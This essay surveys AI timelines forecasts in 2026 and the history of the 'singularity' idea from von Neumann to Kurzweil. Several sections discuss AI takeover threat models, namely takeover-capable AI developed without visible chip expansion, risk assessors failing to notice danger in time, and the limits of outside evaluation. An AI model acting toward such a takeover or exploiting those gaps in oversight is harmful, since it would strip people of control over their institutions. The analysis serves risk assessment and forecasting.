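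In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. If that pace had continued, the 27 months between the scenario's publication and human-level AI would have become about 41, moving the date from mid-2027 to autumn 2028.

The latest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is very different. It came out on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, and calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If METR was right, that put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

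The two grades are compatible because the February grade averages many predictions about 2025, while the November grade covers one quantity at one company in late 2026. One of the graders said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue has also grown faster than the scenario predicted.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the project's original model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

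In November, all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best research team without AI. Lifland's previous median forecast for the system's arrival was around 2030.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. A result that unlikely should make them doubt the model, but it could also be reason to doubt METR's estimate, which might be as low as 1.3. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks dismissing the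 possibility is clearly a mistake.

### A slower course

Ramez Naam expects AI to become superhuman in some subjects without runaway self-improvement. His September post for Noahpinion divides AI self-improvement into five types, which also work as stages of a slower takeoff.

AI companies have reached the first two stages. AI makes their researchers and engineers more productive, and powerful models help to train smaller ones. In the next two stages, AI does more and more of the research without help, but each further improvement is harder to find. In September, Naam saw no clear evidence of the third stage and none at all of the fourth, though the Chinese company Alibaba had claimed something close to the third. The fifth stage is runaway improvement that leads to superintelligence.

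The same kinds of work change first on this course as in Patel's account. Naam expects "narrow superintelligence" in chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming. In these fields, a machine can generate unlimited practice problems and check its own answers without waiting for people or physical experiments. But he doesn't expect superhuman mathematics to bring superhuman judgement about everything else, because AI still needs far more training data than people do and struggles to keep learning from experience.

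Naam and Patel disagree about AI research, which Naam thinks is much messier than mathematics. OpenAI's models needed human help, or failed, on 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. *AI 2027* implied that by July 2026, AI would complete 11-hour programming tasks 80% of the time. That is about 44 times the length Naam estimated for OpenAI's research tasks. The tasks are different, but the gap suggests that a company would need people to direct its research for longer than the scenario implies. Anthropic's figures from the same period also suggest this. Its AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

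Some runs of Davidson and Houlden's simulation closely resemble the course Naam describes. If the initial speed-up is only 2 and r is 0.6, the first doubling of software takes a month and a half, and each later one takes about 15% longer. After roughly ten months, software is improving no faster than it did before AI took over the research. By then the company has gained about five months of software progress, and it needs more chips, more data or a new idea to go faster.

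In practice, AI companies would keep buying chips, so AI would continue to improve quickly by ordinary standards, with better models every few months. Companies would build more data centres and fabs, while people slowly learned how to use AI in offices and factories. Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion and says he is agnostic about Naam's argument, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. The main difference for everyone else would be that governments and businesses had time to respond to each stage before the next arrived.

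Naam's September post used data that ended in July, but METR's later findings suggest that progress at Anthropic had accelerated even while people were directing most of the research. In the forecasts he disputes, AI works alone in 2027 on tasks that would take a person years, so his view should be much easier to test within a year.

### What outsiders could and couldn't see

Outsiders can try the models that companies release and follow the companies' revenue, chip orders, and public results such as a proof or a cyberattack. They can't directly see how good the unreleased models are, how much compute goes into research, or which discoveries are making the research faster.

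People who see only published models can miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that one could look at Anthropic's published models and see a single jump at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. The acceleration became hard to deny only after METR added scores from internal models. When METR's report came out, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

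Sales can also be a misleading sign of how fast AI is progressing. In November, the interviewer Patel reasonably asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue depends on released products, prices, and how quickly customers change the way they work. A company could improve its internal models very quickly for months without its sales rising. Sales could even fall if it moved chips from serving customers to running automated researchers.

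Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also doubts that the people responsible for assessing the risks would notice in time that things were going wrong, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He worries that a company that did notice might be reluctant to hold back a dangerous model because the company's security is too weak to prevent the model from being stolen.

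### Powerful AI before new chip factories

If so much can happen out of sight, new chip factories would be a useful warning. But Greenblatt and Mallen worry that a company could develop takeover-capable AI without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold above its trend.

Greenblatt and Mallen give this about a 75% chance of being feasible if AI that can outperform top human experts arrives before 2040. They put the chance that it will actually happen this way lower, at about 60%, because a company that could do without the extra chips might still get them. They say they might well change both numbers, and they aren't sure whether a threefold expansion would be enough to have the effects they describe.

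People would have warning of a takeoff that required new fabs, partly because fabs are so expensive. To justify building them, AI would need to earn enormous revenue or do much of the chip industry's work, and either would be hard to miss. Governments would then have years to respond while the AI company waited for its chips.

Building them would also give suppliers such as ASML some influence. A supplier that could see how powerful AI had become might demand better safeguards before delivering more machines. If AI became powerful enough through software alone, its developer wouldn't need to negotiate with suppliers for new capacity.

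One commenter on their post considers 60% too high. The commenter argues that hardware, algorithms and spending have grown together, with algorithms always improving faster than anyone could expand chip production, and sees no reason why algorithms should suddenly matter more just as AI becomes capable of a takeover. Greenblatt replied with the calculation of returns to research labour described earlier, which he later corrected.

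Another reader argued that the definition of takeover-capable AI might already include current systems, because a country that alone had today's AI would have a huge advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was a problem and suggested instead that AI becomes takeover-capable when known human institutions, acting over a few months, could no longer prevent a plausible takeover. On this definition, a warning is useful only if it comes several months before AI reaches that threshold.

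### The warnings that already exist

People can see that AI is important before new chip factories are built. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or nearly fivefold each year. Existing chip factories supplied much of this growth by switching to AI chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth at the end of 2025.

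All of this is visible, and it happened without AI systems building any fabs. So Greenblatt and Mallen's argument probably overstates how much would escape public notice without an AI-driven expansion. But the spending shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, not that AI has started to improve itself. Orders for chips looked much the same before and after Anthropic's progress sped up. Even a large new order might not look like a warning amid fivefold growth.

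Suppliers already have some influence over AI companies. These companies rent much of their computing capacity, and the data centre owners could in principle stop renting it to them. Chipmakers have less power over a software-only takeoff, because they can withhold future chips but can't take back the ones they have delivered.

Outside assessments come closest to supplying the missing information, since METR saw the internal models and research records. But these assessments are slow. METR published its findings almost three months after it began work at Anthropic. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a 41% chance of at least three years' worth of progress within four months. An assessment that began at the start of such a burst might not be published until the burst was mostly over.

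Evaluators who worked inside a company all the time could report sooner. Anthropic has committed to having them, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some version of this. But if companies redact the evaluators' reports as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's, the public may learn that progress is accelerating but not why.

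## The singularity as a limit on prediction, and Kurzweil's definition

One of the older meanings of "singularity" is a limit on prediction. People might be unable to foresee what AI systems much smarter than themselves would do, even if AI companies published every record of their research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised another meaning, in which technology transforms human life. A software-only singularity could end useful forecasts about digital technology within months, but it would probably take years to affect people's bodies and homes.

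### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, and he doesn't make clear which of them chose the word "singularity" or mention intelligent machines.

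The word may be more exact than it looks, since Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians. Near one kind of singularity, called a pole, a function grows to infinity. Near an essential singularity, it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term technically, it describes a loss of predictability better than it describes runaway growth. On the next page, he compares von Neumann's political forecasts to "analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond its original domain, which fails at a singularity. But Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, so this reading is a guess.

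In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build the first one before the end of the twentieth century, and that they would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

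Good's explosion has the same feedback loop as a software-only singularity, though he didn't hold the hardware fixed. He also predicted what the world would be like with such machines. In an earlier paper, Good (1962) expected medicine to make giant strides every month, until the elimination of disease led to overpopulation. Cheap robots would put people out of work, and the machines would need to suggest political and economic remedies for the problems they had caused.

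Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that an intelligence explosion would limit how far ahead people could predict. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives his first published use of "singularity", from *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He believed this was already a problem for science-fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible in a story set more than a century ahead.

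Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the idea in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from people working so closely with computers that they become superhumanly intelligent, or from biologists improving the human brain.

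Vinge thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary technological progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

### Vinge's argument in steps

Vinge doesn't lay out his argument as a list, but it has roughly four steps:

1. People will create minds much greater than their own.
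2. Those minds will drive further progress and shape what happens next.
3. People can't model what such minds will think of or decide.
4. So people's forecasts fail for anything that depends on those decisions.

He supports the second step with a comparison to evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can compare courses of action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

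The third step depends on what makes the new minds superior. Vinge calls a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think in better ways. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of experience.

A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to keep up with, but people might still predict roughly what it could achieve by asking what a large group of human scientists would do in a few decades. There is no such comparison for strongly superhuman minds, so the case for a limit on prediction is much better for them.

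Vinge also states his conclusion much more strongly in some places than in others. The writer Kevin Kelly, in a passage reproduced on an Elon University site, quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a later conference talk, Vinge (2005) claimed only that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and added that nothing has to become infinite.

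Even in 1993, Vinge didn't treat the future as completely unknowable. He suggested that thinking about strong superhumanity would give the best guesses about the world after the singularity. He speculated that minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. He also discussed human extinction and the possibility that human-like minds would do minor jobs inside larger ones.

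The weaker claim is easier to defend but hard to distinguish from the ordinary difficulty of long-range forecasting. It is interesting only if it means that forecasts would get worse much faster than usual, or would fail on questions people can normally answer.

### Kurzweil's definition

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He writes in the first chapter that it will change every institution and aspect of life, "from sexuality to spirituality". He expects growth to remain finite but become so steep that it looks like a break in history to people who haven't enhanced their minds.

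Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their technology, so in his view many people will have enhanced their minds. Black Gate's *33 Years to Immortality. Maybe* quotes his prediction that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". Vinge's early list includes a similar merger as one possible route to the singularity, but for Kurzweil it is a large part of the singularity itself.

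Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he describes technology as an evolutionary process that builds on itself. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to work out many of the next generation's details. Each improvement multiplies what came before, which makes progress exponential. He expects exponential progress to continue once technology fully controls its own development.

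Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calculated that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total follows if the pace doubles every decade, so that the first decade contains 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a sum of 20,460.

On that curve, the pace in 2045 is about 23 times the pace in 2000, and 2045 does not stand out from the years around it. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions the link between his trends and any particular event. It also reports his forecast that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires convincingly imitating a person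 in conversation.

Kevin Kelly raised a related objection on his blog, The Technium, in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so people at any point on it see a gentle slope behind them and a steep one ahead. The curve can still cross a threshold that matters, such as when a machine can first do a certain job. The date of that crossing depends on where the threshold is, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine.

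Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he had never meant a point of infinity. He was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that nothing can cross and return. He called seeing past it "difficult rather than impossible", because radiation from a black hole may carry information about what is inside.

Kurzweil makes detailed forecasts about life after the singularity, so he has to allow for some foresight. In his 2001 essay, he predicts immortal, software-based humans and intelligence that spreads through the universe at the speed of light. In the book's epilogue, he defends this kind of forecasting by pointing out that physicists have learned a great deal about black holes without going into one.

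Kurzweil's later work describes the singularity the same way. For the book's fifteenth anniversary, he chose three of his essays to republish, including "We are entering the singularity", a title that suits a gradual period better than a single moment. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

### How the two definitions differ

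| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Minds greater than human | Exponential progress in many technologies, ending in a merger of people and machines |
| What to measure | How badly earlier forecasts fail | How deeply and irreversibly human life has changed |
| Date | Probably between 2005 and 2030 | 2045 |
| Does it require physical change? | No | Yes, at least to human bodies |
| Does it depend on the observer? | Heavily, because some people can foresee more than others | Partly, because the change looks abrupt only to people without enhancements |

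In a 2005 talk, Vinge distinguishes a "soft takeoff", which takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He lists Kurzweil's book under soft takeoff. When the change takes years, people may disagree about when it began and ended, so Kurzweil's date of 2045 is better read as the middle of a period than as a deadline.

Vinge's version depends on the observer because some people can predict more than others. Researchers who have used a company's unreleased models for six months can foresee things that the public can't. The same discovery could be impossible for a government to predict but only mildly surprising to the company that made it.

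### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing several ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect change to continue at its past pace will be wrong. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI and other inventions will arrive.

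Vinge represents the Event Horizon school, whose core claim is that minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could predict what it will do, so the future after its creation is completely unpredictable.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, which starts from the idea that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and AI quickly becomes vastly more intelligent than people.

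The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, people will build smarter minds sooner. Those minds can improve themselves, and the results will be strange. But Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims tend to conflict. Somebody who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that such AI won't change the trend. An intelligence explosion would push progress well above that trend, and if the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can project it. Absolute unpredictability also conflicts with the strong version of the explosion, since "AI will rapidly make itself superintelligent" is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

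A software-only singularity falls under the strong claim about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's condition is that each improvement leads to more than one new improvement. This plays the same role as the condition r > 1 in the growth equation.

A software-only singularity fits Kurzweil's dates much less well. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software doubles ten times in about 40 months. If every doubling took 12 months, as in steady exponential growth, ten doublings would take ten years. Evidence for a software-only singularity would therefore be a reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates, which he based on steady trends, even though he also forecast a "singularity".

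### What would stay predictable

In 1998, a group of writers and researchers published replies to Vinge, collected by the economist Robin Hanson. Several accepted that superhuman minds were coming but rejected the idea that nobody could predict what would happen after they arrived.

The physicist Michael Nielsen began by arguing that a forecast is useful whenever it identifies some outcomes as more likely than others, even if the result remains uncertain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to expect it. Forecasts about a world with superhuman AI might be much less reliable and still be better than nothing.

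Nielsen also noted that physics and mathematics rule out some futures. AI is unlikely ever to send signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that no computer can efficiently solve certain problems. People could therefore learn more about what AI will never do by studying the laws they already know. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future societies, economies and governments, which are already hard to forecast.

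The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict what superhuman minds would do from their goals. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong Event Horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does. But a beginner who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will beat another beginner. Bostrom similarly argued that people who knew what things a superintelligence valued could expect the world to end up with more of those things. He also expected such a mind to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, a forecast close to Kurzweil's.

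This argument depends on how well people know the AI's goals, and Bostrom admitted that its makers could give it the wrong ones by mistake. Even people who knew its goals might not know what it would do to reach them. A beginner who bets on Deep Blue doesn't care which pieces it sacrifices to win, but people would care a great deal about which institutions, jobs or countries an AI sacrificed.

Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison between humans and goldfish. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and groups of people already understand systems too complicated for any one person. Hanson saw no reason why a smarter mind couldn't explain its ideas to them. He thought the future fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, without any sharp horizon.

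This is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand superhuman minds, but it does less to show that people could predict them. A student may understand a proof after a teacher explains it, yet have been unable to predict it. Explanations also take time, so if AI produced important ideas faster than people could read about them, people could understand any one of them and still fall further behind.

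Bostrom's practical objection is harder to answer. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of reaching it to another. Yet in his 2005 talk, Vinge warned against a hard takeoff and recommended public research on enhancing human intelligence. Those preferences make sense only if people can partly foresee what these choices would lead to.

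### The black hole and its horizon

In 1983, Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole. His 1993 paper never mentions black holes. Writers often compare the limit on prediction to a black hole's event horizon rather than its centre, and credit Vinge with the comparison.

The equations of general relativity still work at a black hole's event horizon. They describe what happens to an object as it crosses, and an astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole might notice nothing special at that moment. People outside can't see what happens next. The equations break down at the centre, where they give an infinite density and physicists have no tested theory to replace them.

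The centre of a black hole is therefore the better comparison for Vinge's argument that old models would stop working. The horizon suits Kurzweil, who thinks the models still work but the future is hard to see. An objection to one comparison doesn't automatically refute the other. If people can calculate what lies beyond a horizon, that supports Kurzweil's view, but it doesn't give anyone a model of a superhuman mind.

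Both comparisons also leave out that people would be travelling towards the singularity. The post *The event horizon is near* points out that an observer falling into a black hole always sees the horizon further down. The limit of what people can foresee would similarly keep moving ahead of them. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* mentions the view that some version of the singularity has already happened, since earlier generations could not have predicted a society in which nearly everybody has a phone and the internet.

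Accelerating software progress might reduce how far ahead people can see. Suppose a forecaster can make useful predictions about AI up to four doublings of software in advance. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the forecaster can initially see nearly 31 months ahead. This falls to less than 8 months after four doublings and about 8 weeks after eight. With r = 1, the forecaster could always see four years ahead.

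This version of the limit is more modest than Vinge's "opaque wall", but people could test it by making forecasts about AI every few months, recording how soon each set became useless, and checking whether that time was shrinking. The result might be ambiguous, because forecasters learn from their mistakes and could use better AI to forecast.

### Would a software-only singularity end prediction?

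Suppose a software-only singularity begins in January 2027 and lasts a year. That January, a forecaster could say very little about what AI would be able to do by December. It would be hard to predict whether a new method of attack would defeat the software that protects banks, which scientific problems would still be open, or how much office work a company could hand over to AI, because all of these would depend on discoveries nobody had made yet.

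Forecasts about AI can fail well before that point, as the authors of *AI 2027* found when METR reported its results from Anthropic.

The same forecaster could be much more confident about physical things. If workers were laying a chip factory's foundations in January, the factory would not be producing chips by December. Nearly all the world's houses, roads and power stations would still be there, and a drug that entered its first human trial in the spring would probably not be on sale by then. The physical delays that the rest of the scenario depends on would also make part of the future easy to predict.

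In 1998, the futurist Max More similarly argued that a superintelligence might appear suddenly, but would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and organisations to change the world. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford went further. He thought a small group might take off while most of humanity barely noticed, though the group would still depend on other people for physical power.

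A software-only singularity could therefore meet Vinge's definition in digital work but not in construction. Applying the definition to each field separately stretches it, because Vinge expected the change to throw out "all the previous rules". But it describes the scenario more accurately than a single yes or no would.

People could dispute it from both sides. Construction times mainly show how soon something new could exist, not who will order it, whether a government will allow it, or what will happen to what people have already built. It takes years to build a power grid, but a cyberattack could shut one down in minutes. If AI gained control over governments or armed forces, even very reliable construction schedules would do little to help a forecaster predict what life would be like in two years.

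The scenario might not produce the kind of mind that Vinge's argument needs. Vinge would call the AI systems at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation weakly superhuman, since their only advantages over human researchers are speed and numbers. They might improve into something much greater, or they might become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms but remain ordinary at politics, business and persuasion. In the second case, forecasts about AI research would fail, but forecasts about elections might be no worse than usual.

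### Would it meet Kurzweil's definition?

A software-only singularity probably wouldn't meet Kurzweil's definition at first. At the end of 2027, people in this scenario would have the same bodies and homes, and most of the same illnesses, as at the start of the year. Some might have lost their jobs or started talking to AI for most of the day. These are large changes, but they fall well short of merging with machines or ending death from old age.

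Kurzweil's definition would become relevant as the effects reached medicine and manufacturing. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years of compressed progress in biology began in 2028, they would end between 2033 and 2038. By the earlier estimates, multiplying the number of robots by 1,000 from 2028 would take 4 to 13 years, ending between about 2032 and 2041. All of these dates are before 2045, so the scenario could fail to meet Kurzweil's definition for years and still meet it earlier than he predicted. But it might not meet the definition by 2045 if regulators were slow to approve brain implants or if most people didn't want them.

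Kurzweil could object that this puts too much weight on bodies. He also expects the distinction between physical and virtual reality to disappear. If people spent most of their waking lives in virtual worlds that AI had made, software alone might transform human life, though they would need equipment to enter those worlds and enough chips to run them.

Kurzweil defined the singularity by changes to human life, but he chose 2045 based on the amount of machine intelligence. A software-only singularity could increase that amount enormously before anybody's body had changed, so someone judging by machine intelligence might say the singularity had arrived in 2027, even though human life had not yet changed enough to meet Kurzweil's definition. He expected both changes to happen together because he thought people would connect their brains to the machines as the machines improved.

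The word "irreversibly" creates another difficulty. If AI took over in the way Greenblatt and Mallen worry about and people could never regain control, the takeover would have irreversibly transformed human life on the first day, even if people still lived in the same homes.

Bostrom considered nearly this case in 1998, in which superintelligence arrives without the technology to rebuild the physical world quickly. He thought there might still be a singularity, because conscious experience and intelligent thought could be among the most important features of the world. On that view, a data centre full of new minds could be a greater change than any number of new buildings. Anyone who doubts that the systems are conscious, or who counts only changes to human life, has much less reason to agree.
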